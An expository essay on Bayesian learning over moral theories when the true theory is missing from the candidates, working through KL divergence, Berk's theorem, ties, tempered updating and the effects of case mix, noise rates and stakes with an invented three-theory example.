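# Bayesian moral learning when the true moral theory is not among the candidates

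## How a learner can hold and revise credences over moral theories

Bayesian moral learning applies the rules of probability to uncertainty about right and wrong. A learner, which may be a person or an AI system, starts with several moral theories, which are general accounts of which acts are permissible. One example is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. The learner divides its confidence among the theories by giving each a credence, a number from 0 to 1, and revises these credences as evidence comes in. The theories that start with credences above 0 make up the learner's candidate family.

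Much of the theory of Bayesian learning assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates, which is a strong assumption in ethics. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out that every past generation committed grave wrongs because of false moral views, and say they would be extremely surprised if ours were the first generation whose views were even broadly right.

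The uncertainty is moral rather than factual. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know everything about the nets and still not know whether she has to donate, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

MacAskill and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to moral theories against the objection that a true moral theory is presumably true of necessity, so any theory's chance of being true is either 1 or 0. They point out that whether the 1000th digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who has not worked it out can reasonably have a credence of 0.1 and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1. They acknowledge that this conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth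 a probability of 1, and they leave that problem for another time.

### Bayes' rule with theories as the hypotheses

A learner's prior is its credence in a theory before it sees the evidence. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. The posterior is the learner's credence afterwards. For a theory T and evidence E, Bayes' rule connects them:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

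Here P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates. Because the sum includes only the candidates, their posteriors always add up to 1, however badly they all predicted the evidence. Two rival theories are easier to compare using odds. The odds between them after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Philosophers call the norm behind the formula conditionalisation. A learner who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should set its new credence in any claim to its old credence in that claim given E. Vallinder (2018) states this norm in *Bayesian Variations*, a doctoral thesis partly about moral credences.

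The likelihood is the awkward term because a moral theory alone gives no probability to what anyone will say. Utilitarianism may imply that an act is permissible without implying that a particular person will call it permissible. So the learner needs a further assumption about how its evidence depends on the moral truth. Its evidence is the moral judgments of a person or group, called the teacher. The simplest assumption is that the teacher's answer about a case agrees with the true theory's verdict ("permissible" or "not permissible") except in a fixed share of cases, called the noise rate. With 10% noise, a candidate theory gives probability 0.9 to an answer that agrees with its own verdict and 0.1 to one that does not.

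### What can count as evidence

MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" to mean anything that ought to change one's credence in some fundamental moral claim, whether an experience, an argument or an intuition.

Vallinder takes testimony as the paradigm case. The learner becomes certain of the report, "person A reports that N", but not of the moral claim N. The report supports N if the learner's credence in N is higher given the report than without it. Suppose someone the learner trusts reports that it is impermissible to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of several. The learner's credence in Kantian deontology, a theory of strict duties, then goes up, and its credence in utilitarianism goes down. The learner need not treat the speaker as an expert whose credence it simply copies. Vallinder thinks that would be harder to justify, because a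 moral adviser, unlike a meteorologist, has little or no track record to consult.

A report can be a case verdict, which classes one option as permissible or impermissible, or a pairwise preference, which ranks one option above another. The two forms nearly coincide when there are only two options. MacAskill and colleagues count an option as permissible only if no available option is better, so calling one of the two impermissible amounts to preferring the other. With more options, learning that A is better than B shows that B is impermissible but not whether A is permissible, because a third option may be better than A. Updating works the same way for both forms. A candidate theory that ranks A above B gives a high probability to the report that A is better, so when that report arrives, the theory gains credence relative to any candidate that ranks B above A.

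Feelings can also be evidence. Noticing that she feels guilty should make someone more confident that she did wrong if she believes that guilt tracks wrongness and the feeling was at least somewhat surprising, but not if she thinks that guilt merely keeps people obedient. Vallinder also raises the possibility of judging theories by their track records. Bentham used utilitarianism to argue for equal rights for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts, and opinion has since moved towards his views, while several of Kant's firm views have lost support. Vallinder offers this comparison only to show that such a test is possible. The comparison treats present opinion as the measure of truth, and perhaps the two men just differed in temperament.

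Sometimes the learner cannot be sure what it has learned, as with conflicting testimony or mixed emotions. For these cases, Vallinder suggests a more general rule, Jeffrey conditionalisation. The learner works out the credence it would have in a moral theory given each possible piece of evidence, then averages these credences, weighting each by how probable that evidence now seems.

In every one of these cases the update depends on what the learner believes about the link between the evidence and the truth. A calculation by MacAskill and colleagues shows how much hangs on that belief. The head of a foundation has 1% credence that raising hens outside cages has a certain moral value, and 99% credence that it has none. She can consult the philosophical literature, and she assumes that the weight of argument there comes down on the right side 90% of the time. If the literature favours the hens,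 her posterior is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3%.

Had she assumed 75% reliability, the same finding would have taken her to 2.9%, and with 70% she would have reached only 2.3%.

These differences matter once she has to act. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across the candidate theories, weighted by the learner's credence in each. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, at least where the theories measure choiceworthiness on a common scale. In their example, if hens matter, $10 million spent on cage-free campaigns does 38 times as much good as the same sum spent on bed nets, so the hens should get the money once her credence that they do matter passes about 2.6%. With the same prior and evidence, she changes her grant if she assumes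 her source is 75% reliable, but not if she assumes it is 70% reliable.

### When the truth is outside the candidate family

A learner is misspecified when none of its candidate theories, with the likelihood assigned to it, matches the process that produces the evidence. People tend to confuse two different faults here.

When a learner's moral theories predict the teacher's judgments badly, the true theory may be missing, or the learner may have it but be wrong about the teacher. Suppose the learner assumes that the teacher errs in 10% of cases of every kind, but the teacher is well-off and wrongly approves 60% of proposals that take from the poor. Even under the true theory, the learner then expects the teacher to approve only 10% of these proposals. A learner that lacks the true theory needs to do more moral thinking, but one that is wrong about the teacher's errors needs a better account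 of the teacher, which moral thinking can't supply.

Evidence alone cannot raise the credence of a theory T whose prior is 0, because the numerator in Bayes' rule is then 0 whatever the likelihood. It can raise a tiny prior quickly. For example, if a theory starts at one in a million against a single rival, with 10% noise in the answers, each answer that agrees with the theory and not with the rival multiplies its odds by nine. Seven such answers in a row bring the odds to better than four to one in its favor.

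Vallinder discusses regularity, a norm that forbids such dogmatism by requiring a positive prior for every possibility, so that evidence can always change the learner's credences. But in the version he finds most plausible, the norm covers only propositions that the learner can entertain, so a learner who has never thought of the true theory can still satisfy it. Such a learner has no credence in the theory at all, which is different from having zero credence in it. The effect on conditionalisation is the same, because the rule only redistributes credence among the possibilities already on the list. To get out of this position, the learner needs something else, such as coming to think of the theory (awareness growth) or having set some credence aside beforehand for "none of the above" (a catch-all).

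Statisticians have names for the possible relations between a list of models and the truth, and they take them from work by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith in 1994. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, set them out, with M standing for the list:

- **M-closed:** the true model is on the list, and the analyst does not know which one it is.
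- **M-complete:** the true model exists but is not on the list. The analyst works with the listed models anyway, because they are easier to compute with or to explain than the model the analyst actually believes.
- **M-open:** the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

A philosopher who believes a complicated pluralist theory but reasons with three textbook theories for convenience is in the M-complete setting. One who thinks all the existing theories are wrong and has nothing better to offer is in the M-open setting. A third learner is in trouble because the true theory is missing from their list and they don't know it, so they calculate as if the problem were M-closed. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, warn that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed will often yield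 a biased predictor based on a wrong model. Yao and colleagues note that, with enough evidence, the posterior settles on the single listed model closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The labels vary across the literature. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) uses only M-closed and M-open, and counts every list without the true model as M-open. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) has an "M-completed" view, which gives up the idea of a true model but keeps a reference model. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model, so it would be inappropriate to assume there is one. Clarke and Yao follow the same usage and give the example of Shakespeare's complete works, treated as a sequence of letters.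 They say that no analysis of the sequence, however sophisticated, would enable anyone to generate a 155th sonnet.

### What "the true theory" means

In Bernardo and Smith's version of M-open, a true model exists but is not among the candidates, whereas Le and Clarke's version has no true model. Many philosophers would say that ethics has no true theory either. The assumption here is that there is a true moral theory and that the teacher's judgments track it imperfectly. This presupposes cognitivism, the view that moral claims can be true or false. Vallinder defends probabilistic credences in moral claims only on the condition that cognitivism is true, and MacAskill and colleagues think that non-cognitivists have a very hard time making sense of moral uncertainty at all.

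A reader who rejects all this can take "the truth" in a weaker sense, as whatever pattern the teacher's judgments follow. The mathematics stays the same, but the line between truth and error moves. Suppose the teacher systematically excuses people of his own class. On the strong reading, his excuses are mistakes that a good learner would discount. On the weak reading, they are part of the pattern to learn, and only haphazard departures from it count as noise.

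Even the weak reading requires a stable pattern. Clarke and Yao make the general point that if successive observations come from unrelated distributions, the first may not help predict the second. If a teacher's standards drifted without any order, the learner would face an M-open problem in Le and Clarke's sense, and there would be no fact about which candidate is closest.

### A running example

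An invented example with three types of case makes the later arguments easier to check. In each, the question is whether the act is permissible.

In a HARM case, injuring one person spares several others. In a BURDEN case, taking something from the worst-off produces a larger total benefit. In a TRANSFER case, taking a rich person's surplus relieves severe need. The HARM and BURDEN cases resemble two decisions that MacAskill and colleagues use, one about killing one person to save ten and the other about accepting an unequal distribution for the sake of a larger total.

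The three candidate theories are utilitarian (U), rights-based (R) and egalitarian (E). U counts total welfare, which all three acts increase. R rules out injuring people or taking what belongs to them, whatever the benefit. E gives priority to the worst-off, so it rules out BURDEN and supports TRANSFER. It permits HARM because the people involved start out equally well off and fewer of them end up injured. The true theory is not among the candidates, though someone could easily hold it. It combines a ban on injuring some people for the sake of others with a concern for the worst-off.

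| Type of case | Share of evidence (case mix 1) | True theory (unlisted) | U | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 30% | no | yes | no | yes |
| BURDEN | 30% | no | yes | no | no |
| TRANSFER | 40% | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two learners, System A and System B, receive the same evidence. System A considers U and R, and System B considers U and E. None of these candidates agrees with the true theory in all three rows, so the learners would still lack one that does if they pooled their lists.

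The teacher's answer differs from the true verdict 10% of the time, independently from case to case, and both systems assume a 10% noise rate for every candidate theory. In a HARM case, for example, R gives "not permissible" a probability of 0.9 and U gives it 0.1, so one such answer multiplies System A's odds on R against U by nine. Because the assumed noise rate is correct, the missing theory is the only flaw in either system.

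## Why the posterior settles on the closest candidate

As the teacher's answers come in, System A's odds on the rights-based theory R against the utilitarian theory U keep rising and falling, because the teacher's judgments follow a theory that agrees with R on injury and with U on the rich person's surplus. System A still becomes almost certain of R, even though each candidate is partly right. This follows from Bayes' rule and would happen with any subject matter.

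### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Suppose the true process gives probability p(y) to an answer y, and a candidate theory T, together with its assumed noise rate, gives it probability q(y). When y arrives, the candidate's log-likelihood falls short of the true one by ln p(y) − ln q(y). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average shortfall, with each answer weighted by how often it really occurs:

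D(T) = Σ p(y) × ln [p(y) / q(y)]

If the evidence contains several types of case, one calculates this sum for each type and averages the results, weighting each type by its share of the cases. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats. A loss of one nat means the candidate's likelihood has shrunk by a factor of about 2.72 relative to that of the true theory.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the candidate's probabilities match the true ones. It is infinite if the candidate gives probability 0 to an answer that sometimes occurs, so the posterior probability of a theory with no allowance for error would fall to 0 at the teacher's first mistake. The divergence also depends on which distribution is the true one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a candidate gives heads a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.37 nats per toss. Swapping the two probabilities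 raises it to 0.51.

In the running example, a candidate with the right verdict on a case matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and loses nothing. A candidate with the wrong verdict has them the wrong way round, and loses

0.9 × ln (0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.758 nats.

| Candidate | HARM (30%) | BURDEN (30%) | TRANSFER (40%) | Divergence under case mix 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
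| U | 1.758 | 1.758 | 0 | 1.055 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1.758 | 0.703 |
| E | 1.758 | 0 | 0 | 0.527 |

The egalitarian theory E is the closest of the three and U is the furthest away. Their error rates follow the same order, at 30% for E, 40% for R and 60% for U. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, study classifiers, which are rules that sort each case into one of two classes, much as a moral theory sorts acts into permissible and impermissible. They show that for any fixed noise rate below 50%, a classifier's log-likelihood falls by the same amount with each additional error. So when all the candidates share one noise rate, the closest is the one that disagrees with the teacher least often.

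### Berk's theorem

The statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to a posterior when the model is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a particular set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. The survey *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with being the first to study the question, and with noticing the connection to KL divergence. Economists now use the theorem to model people who learn from data with a mistaken picture of the world. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, states it in terms of the hypotheses that minimise the divergence. If S is the set of candidates with the smallest D, and N is any neighbourhood of S, then with probability 1

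P(N | first n answers) → 1 as n → ∞.

When a single candidate in a finite family has the smallest divergence, its credence goes to 1 as evidence accumulates. The theorem does not require that divergence to be small, so this happens even if every candidate is a terrible theory.

For a finite family, the proof needs only Bayes' rule and the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws from the same process tends to its expected value. Take System A's two candidates. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so after n answers

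ln (odds of R over U) = ln (prior odds) + Σ ln [q_R(y) / q_U(y)],

where the sum has one term for each answer. The next step is to find the expected value of a term. One can write ln (q_R / q_U) as ln (p / q_U) − ln (p / q_R), because the true probability p cancels. Averaged over what the teacher really answers, ln (p / q_U) is D(U) and ln (p / q_R) is D(R). So each answer adds D(U) − D(R) to the log odds on average. The learner never has to know p, and has no way of learning from the odds how large either divergence is, because only the difference between them shows up.

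By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n tends to D(U) − D(R). The prior odds contribute a fixed amount, which tends to zero when divided by n. If R is closer than U, the log odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of answers, and the odds grow exponentially. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) uses the same two-candidate argument to make Berk's result intuitive. With more candidates, one compares the closest with each rival. Each rival's odds against it tend to zero, and so does the sum of those odds, since there are finitely many rivals. The credence in the closest candidate therefore tends to 1.

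### System A after a hundred cases

Under case mix 1, D(U) − D(R) is 0.352 nats, so after 100 cases the log odds in favour of R average 35.2 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

Counting answers gives the same result. U permits all three kinds of act and R forbids all three, so every "not permissible" multiplies the odds of R over U by nine and every "permissible" divides them by nine. The true verdict is "not permissible" in 60% of cases. With 10% noise, the teacher gives that answer in 54% + 4% = 58% of all cases. A typical run of 100 cases therefore has 58 answers for R and 42 for U, which multiplies the odds by 9^(58 − 42) = 9^16, or about 1.85 × 10^15.

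R is still wrong about every TRANSFER case, which is 40% of the evidence. If R were true, the teacher would contradict it about 10 times in 100, but here the teacher contradicts it 42 times. Each contradiction multiplies R's likelihood by a number nine times smaller than an agreement would. But U is the only other candidate, so R can lose credence only to U, and the teacher contradicts U 58 times.

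Chance can put U ahead early on. After 100 cases, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 22 nats, so U is ahead in roughly 4% of runs. After 1,000 cases, the average is 352 nats and the standard deviation is only 69, so the chance that U is ahead is less than one in a million. A strong prior against R would delay this outcome but not change it. If System A had started at odds of a million to one against R, it would need about 39 more cases on average to make up the difference.

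System A learns more slowly because the true theory is missing. If R had been true, the log odds would have grown by 1.758 nats a case, five times as fast. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes the same effect with coins. A learner considers two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time, but the real figure is 60%. After 50 tosses there is still about a 10% chance that the better hypothesis, 80%, has not pulled ahead. If the real figure were 80%, that chance would be negligible.

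System B, whose candidates are U and E, shows how evidence against every candidate can leave the posterior unchanged. Both theories wrongly permit the act in HARM cases. Each "not permissible" there counts against both by the same factor of nine, so their relative odds stay the same. Only the BURDEN cases distinguish U from E, and they shift System B's log odds towards E by an average of 0.527 nats per case.

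### Ties

Berk noted that the asymptotic carrier, the set of candidates on which the posterior concentrates, may contain more than one point, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges. A learner with two equally good candidates therefore may not end up with half its credence in each.

Suppose the candidates are R and E, and that HARM and TRANSFER cases are equally common. R is right about HARM and wrong about TRANSFER, while E is the other way round, so the two are equally far from the truth. They agree about BURDEN cases, so those don't affect the odds. In HARM and TRANSFER cases, "not permissible" favours R and "permissible" favours E, and the teacher gives each answer half the time. The log odds therefore follow a symmetric random walk, in which each of these answers moves them up or down by ln 9 (2.197 nats) with equal probability.

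The average position of such a walk is zero, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 cases, the standard deviation is about 22 nats. The learner is exactly undecided in only 8% of runs. In another 16%, one theory is two answers ahead, which gives odds of 81 to 1. In the remaining 76%, the odds are at least 6,561 to 1. So the learner usually becomes almost certain of one of two equally wrong theories, and which one depends only on chance differences in the sample.

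In about one run in five, the learner also favours a different theory after 200 such cases than it did after 100. A symmetric random walk keeps returning to zero, although the waits tend to get longer, so the posterior swings between near-certainty in R and near-certainty in E for ever. The technical note *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this "Berk's paradox" and criticises the posterior from any one dataset for not reflecting that the two models are equally good and would each win half the time on freshly drawn data.

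Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave like ties for a long time. If 51% of the cases that matter were HARM and 49% were TRANSFER, R would be the closer theory by 0.035 nats per case. The learner would need about 3,900 such cases before R's expected lead equalled one standard deviation of the random walk.

Something similar happens when biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees. A Bayesian analysis of DNA or protein sequences gives a posterior probability for each grouping of species. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the positions in the sequences with replacement and counts how often the same grouping appears. *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) compared the two on real proteins and found that posterior probabilities reached 100% for groupings with bootstrap support of only about 80%.

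The tied moral theories produce a gap of the same size between the posterior and the bootstrap. Suppose 100 cases yield 55 answers for R and 45 for E. The posterior odds for R are then 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. But if we redraw 100 answers from that sample with replacement, R comes out ahead only about 82% of the time. This doesn't prove that the biologists' posteriors were overconfident for the same reason, or that the bootstrap figure was the better one. On simulated data, Mar and colleagues found that the posteriors were only somewhat higher than the bootstrap figures.

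*Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* reports an example closer to a real tie, Susko's analysis of four species whose lineages all split at the same moment. No tree that groups the species into pairs is correct in this case, but every such tree can approximate the truth equally well if the branch between the pairs is made vanishingly short. When two of the lineages had changed much more than the others, the posterior from very long sequences tended to favour the tree that paired those two. So even when candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may still favour one of them more often than the others.

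A different kind of tie arises when two candidates give every possible answer the same probability. If System B's evidence had no BURDEN cases, U and E would never differ, and their odds would stay at their prior value. Jin shows that this changes if the learner has a continuous range of hypotheses. In his example, a worker with a poor career is trying to learn her ability and how favourable her circumstances are. Zero ability would explain her results whatever her circumstances. So would one particular positive level of ability, if her circumstances exactly cancelled it out. The two explanations fit equally well, but Jin proves that she comes to believe she has zero ability.

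The posterior settles on zero ability because that explanation covers a line of hypotheses, one for every level of circumstances, whereas the other explanation is a single point. As data accumulate, the hypotheses that still fit almost perfectly shrink to a thin strip around the line and a tiny disc around the point, and the disc's area shrinks faster. A smooth prior gives credence in proportion to area, so nearly all the credence ends up in the strip. Jin describes this result, which comes from Bayesian updating alone, as a preference for explanations that need fewer coincidences.

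### What the proof takes for granted

The argument for the finite family assumes that the closest candidate has a positive prior, that every candidate gives some probability to every answer that can occur, and that the answers are independent draws from a fixed mix of cases. If the mix keeps changing, there may be no single closest theory for the posterior to settle on. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* covers learners whose actions affect what they observe, and proves that the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that are nearly the closest given how often the learner has taken each action so far.

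A learner that chooses which cases to ask about based on its current beliefs may keep switching between candidates. Suppose its candidates are R and E, and it asks only about TRANSFER cases when it believes R and only about HARM cases when it believes E. It would then always be collecting evidence against the candidate it currently believes. Jin credits Nyarko with showing in 1991 that a misspecified agent's actions can cycle for ever in this way.

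The proof also assumes that the list of candidates is finite. Each rival's odds eventually shrink to zero, but with infinitely many rivals, some may fit the evidence well by luck at any given moment. For an infinite list, the law of large numbers therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, found conditions under which the posterior is guaranteed to settle on the closest candidate. They measure how quickly it does so with a distance ε that shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The prior must put at least e^(−Lnε²) of its mass, where L is a constant, on candidates almost as close as the closest, so that these candidates don't start with too little credence. The family must also be simple enough that at most e^(nε²) groups can cover the more distant candidates, and the evidence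 must be able to distinguish each group from the closest candidate. Each group loses credence exponentially fast, so the groups' total credence goes to zero as long as their number does not grow faster than the credence of each one shrinks.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) gives a simpler proof of much of this. It also gives examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate even though the prior gives enough credence to candidates nearly as close to the truth as the closest one. Its central result is about convex sets of candidates, which contain every mixture of their members. If every member of such a set is further from the truth than the closest candidate by some fixed margin, the credence in the set goes to zero. Convexity matters because a learner that spreads its credence over a group of theories predicts with a mixture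 of them, and a mixture can be much closer to the truth than any theory in it.

### A lucky rule at every sample size

Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which the posterior never settles on the closest candidate. The learner has an endless list of classifiers and estimates their noise rate from the data. One classifier is good and all the others are worse.

Suppose the good classifier is wrong in 20% of cases, at random, and each bad classifier is wrong in 35%. The bad classifiers are all correct in the easy 30% of cases, and in the other 70% each is right half the time, at random and independently of the others. After 100 cases, about 70 of them hard, the chance that a given bad classifier has made no mistakes is about 1 in 2^70. But the list is endless, so one of the first 2^70 or so bad classifiers will probably have a perfect record.

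That lucky classifier has a tiny prior because it is so far down the list. But the prior can fall only a little faster than 1/k for the kth classifier, in which case it puts the lucky classifier about 70 bits behind in log posterior (bits are like nats, but use base-2 logarithms). The good classifier's 20 or so mistakes put it about 72 bits behind. Ignoring smaller terms, which matter less as the sample grows, the lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior.

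On new cases the lucky classifier goes back to being wrong 35% of the time, but by then another classifier further down the list has a perfect record and takes its place. Grünwald and Langford prove that this continues however much data the learner collects. If the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the learner's error rate can stay as high as about 36%, even if the best classifier starts with a prior of 0.99.

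If the list had contained a classifier and noise rate that matched the true process exactly, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins would have guaranteed convergence to that process. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) argues that, in estimating probability distributions, the posterior fails to converge to the true distribution only if the prior contains more precise knowledge of that distribution than any realistic learner would have. Grünwald and Langford's learner can fail without such knowledge, as long as its prior falls off slowly.

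Their result also holds when the good classifier is the best possible rule for every case, provided that its errors all fall in the hard cases while the learner assumes they are spread evenly. In moral terms, the learner would have the true theory on its list and be wrong only about when the teacher makes mistakes.

None of this affects System A, because a finite family is always simple enough for the law of large numbers to hold for all its theories at once. Grünwald and Langford's example matters for a learner that can keep inventing theories, for instance by adding exceptions to the ones it has. If it has enough theories with enough exceptions, one of them will fit whatever the teacher has said so far.

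### Down-weighting the likelihood

Grünwald and Langford concede that most Bayesians don't use yes-or-no classifiers in quite this way. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore looked for the same problem in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. Linear regression models a number as a weighted sum of other numbers plus random noise.

In their main experiment, the learner chose among models with up to 50 predictor variables, only four of which mattered. Every model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but a fair coin flip determined how each observation was generated. On heads, all the values were exactly zero, so there was no noise. On tails, the noise was twice the average the models had to account for. The candidates included the closest model, which had the right four variables and the right weights and predicted as well as any model could. The zeros seemed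 likely to help the learner, since they lay exactly on the line it was trying to find.

The standard posterior nonetheless favoured needlessly complex models and predicted badly. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the closest model. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the learner had 100 variables to choose from, which suggests that with infinitely many it might never recover. When the noise really was equal everywhere, standard Bayesian updating worked very well. The results are averages over 30 runs.

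Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to mixtures of models. No single model could represent noise that was absent half the time, but a mixture of several complex models came closer. The mixture gave the observed data a higher probability than the closest single model did, which is what Bayes' rule weights models by, but the mixture's squared error was much larger.

Their remedy is to temper the update. One raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

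new credence in T ∝ P(E | T)^η × P(T)

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the evidence. Values in between make each observation count for less, so the posterior stays spread out for longer and the prior, which gives less weight to needlessly complex models, keeps more of its influence.

The difficulty is choosing η. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and averages the candidates' log-losses on the next observation, weighted by the current posterior. It then keeps the η with the lowest total. The algorithm has to score the candidates individually because scoring their blended prediction, which is how a Bayesian would naturally learn η, tends to give a value close to 1 and does not solve the problem.

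With SafeBayes, the learner quickly found the right four variables. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as when the noise was equal everywhere, as one would expect when half the observations are uninformative zeros. Its predictions were slightly worse in the experiment where the models were correct. Several standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data "evilly", and that someone still needs to check whether real data cause the same trouble.

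Tempering would help System A much less. It multiplies the evidence's contribution to the log odds by η. With η = 0.4 and equal priors, the typical odds after 100 cases fall from about 2 × 10^15 to about 1.3 million to one, but they still favour R and still grow without limit. SafeBayes might not choose a low η here, because it picks values far below 1 only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and System A's posterior concentrates quickly. To stop the odds from growing, η would have to shrink about as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of answers. In that case, 10,000 answers would move System A no further than 10 answers in the same proportions.

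## What "closest" depends on: the cases, the noise and the stakes

When the teacher's answers come from case mix 1, System A puts almost all its probability on the rights-based theory R. Suppose the teacher, with the same moral views and 10% error rate, instead answers questions from mix 2, which is 10% HARM, 10% BURDEN and 80% TRANSFER. The new mix changes the divergences of the same candidates.

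| Candidate | Wrong about | Divergence under mix 1 | Divergence under mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | HARM, BURDEN | 1.055 | 0.352 |
| R | TRANSFER | 0.703 | 1.406 |
| E | HARM | 0.527 | 0.176 |

R is wrong about every TRANSFER case, and these cases now make up most of the evidence, so System A settles on U. In a typical run of 100 cases, 74 answers favor U and 26 favor R, which multiplies the odds of U over R by 9^48, or about 6 × 10^45.

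### Which cases the learner sees

System A switches from R to U when TRANSFER cases reach half of the evidence, because R is wrong about exactly those cases and U is wrong about all the others. If the true theory had been on the list, changing the mix of cases could not have altered the outcome, because the true theory has zero divergence under every mix. The mix would have affected only how fast the rival theories lost probability relative to the true one, provided that the evidence included some cases on which they differ from it.

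For some pairs of false theories, changing the mix of cases also cannot reverse which is closer to the truth. E is wrong about HARM, while U is wrong about HARM and BURDEN, so E can never be further from the truth than U. System B, which chooses between those two, settles on E under both mixes. R and U have no errors in common, so either can be closer, depending on the mix.

Moral theories don't specify how often each kind of case should come up, so the learner uses whatever mix is in its evidence. Philosophy students discuss runaway trolleys far more often than people encounter them, while a tax authority deals mostly with cases like TRANSFER. If System A learned from mix 1 and then decided cases in the proportions of mix 2, it would give the wrong verdict in 80% of them, whereas U, which it rejected at odds of 10^15 to one, would have been wrong in 20%.

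Whoever picks the questions can therefore determine System A's conclusion by making TRANSFER cases more or less than half of the list, even if the teacher answers every question sincerely. A teacher can also change the mix unintentionally, for example by skipping most questions about injury because they are distressing.

### Confident theories and vague ones

So far every candidate has had the same assumed noise rate, so the closest has been the one with the fewest errors. But noise rates can differ between candidates. A competent teacher is less likely to make mistakes when applying a few sharp principles than when weighing many considerations, so whoever specifies the likelihoods may assign a lower noise rate to a theory of the first kind.

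Suppose System B assumes only 1% noise for E but keeps 10% for U, while the teacher still errs 10% of the time. E now loses 0.144 nats per case where its verdict is right, because the teacher errs more often than the assumed 1%. Where its verdict is wrong, it loses 3.82 nats, more than twice U's loss on a case U gets wrong. E's divergence under mix 1 rises from 0.527 to 1.247, above U's 1.055, so System B settles on U even though U is wrong about every case E gets wrong and about the BURDEN cases as well.

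This result arises because confident errors lower a theory's log-likelihood much more than confident successes raise it. Cutting the assumed noise from 10% to 1% adds 0.095 nats for each answer that agrees with the theory's verdict and subtracts 2.3 nats for each answer that disagrees. The cut therefore raises the theory's total log-likelihood only if fewer than about one answer in 25 disagrees.

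A theory can avoid such losses by having no opinions. Let V be a candidate so vague that it gives "permissible" and "not permissible" a probability of 50% each in every case. It loses

0.9 × ln (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.368 nats

per case under any mix. With the original 10% noise rate for U, R and E, V is closer to the truth than all three of them under mix 1. A learner that listed all four would become certain of V, which never tells anyone what to do, and would discard E, which gives the right verdict in 70% of cases. With 10% noise, a theory loses to V once it is wrong about more than 21% of cases.

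The learner's preference for V over E is defensible. E with 10% noise implies that the teacher will agree with E 90% of the time, but the real figure is 66%, so anyone who bet on the teacher's answers at those odds would do worse than someone who treated each answer as a coin toss. The problem is E's noise rate. At 34% noise, E's divergence would fall to 0.316, below V's, which is one reason to let the learner estimate the rate. A learner with a fixed rate can only judge each theory together with that rate, so it cannot favor E's verdicts while rejecting the 10% noise. It also scores theories only by how well they predict the teacher's answers, although people consult a moral theory mainly to find out what to do.

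### What is at stake

KL divergence does not weight mistakes by how much they matter. A theory loses as many nats for a wrong verdict about a white lie as for a wrong verdict about a massacre.

Suppose theory G is wrong in 1% of cases, all grave, and each mistake does 1,000 units of harm. Theory S is wrong in 5% of cases, all small, and each mistake does one unit. With 10% noise, G's divergence is 0.018 and S's is 0.088, so the learner comes to believe G. Acting on G does 10 units of harm per case on average, 200 times as much as the 0.05 units from acting on S.

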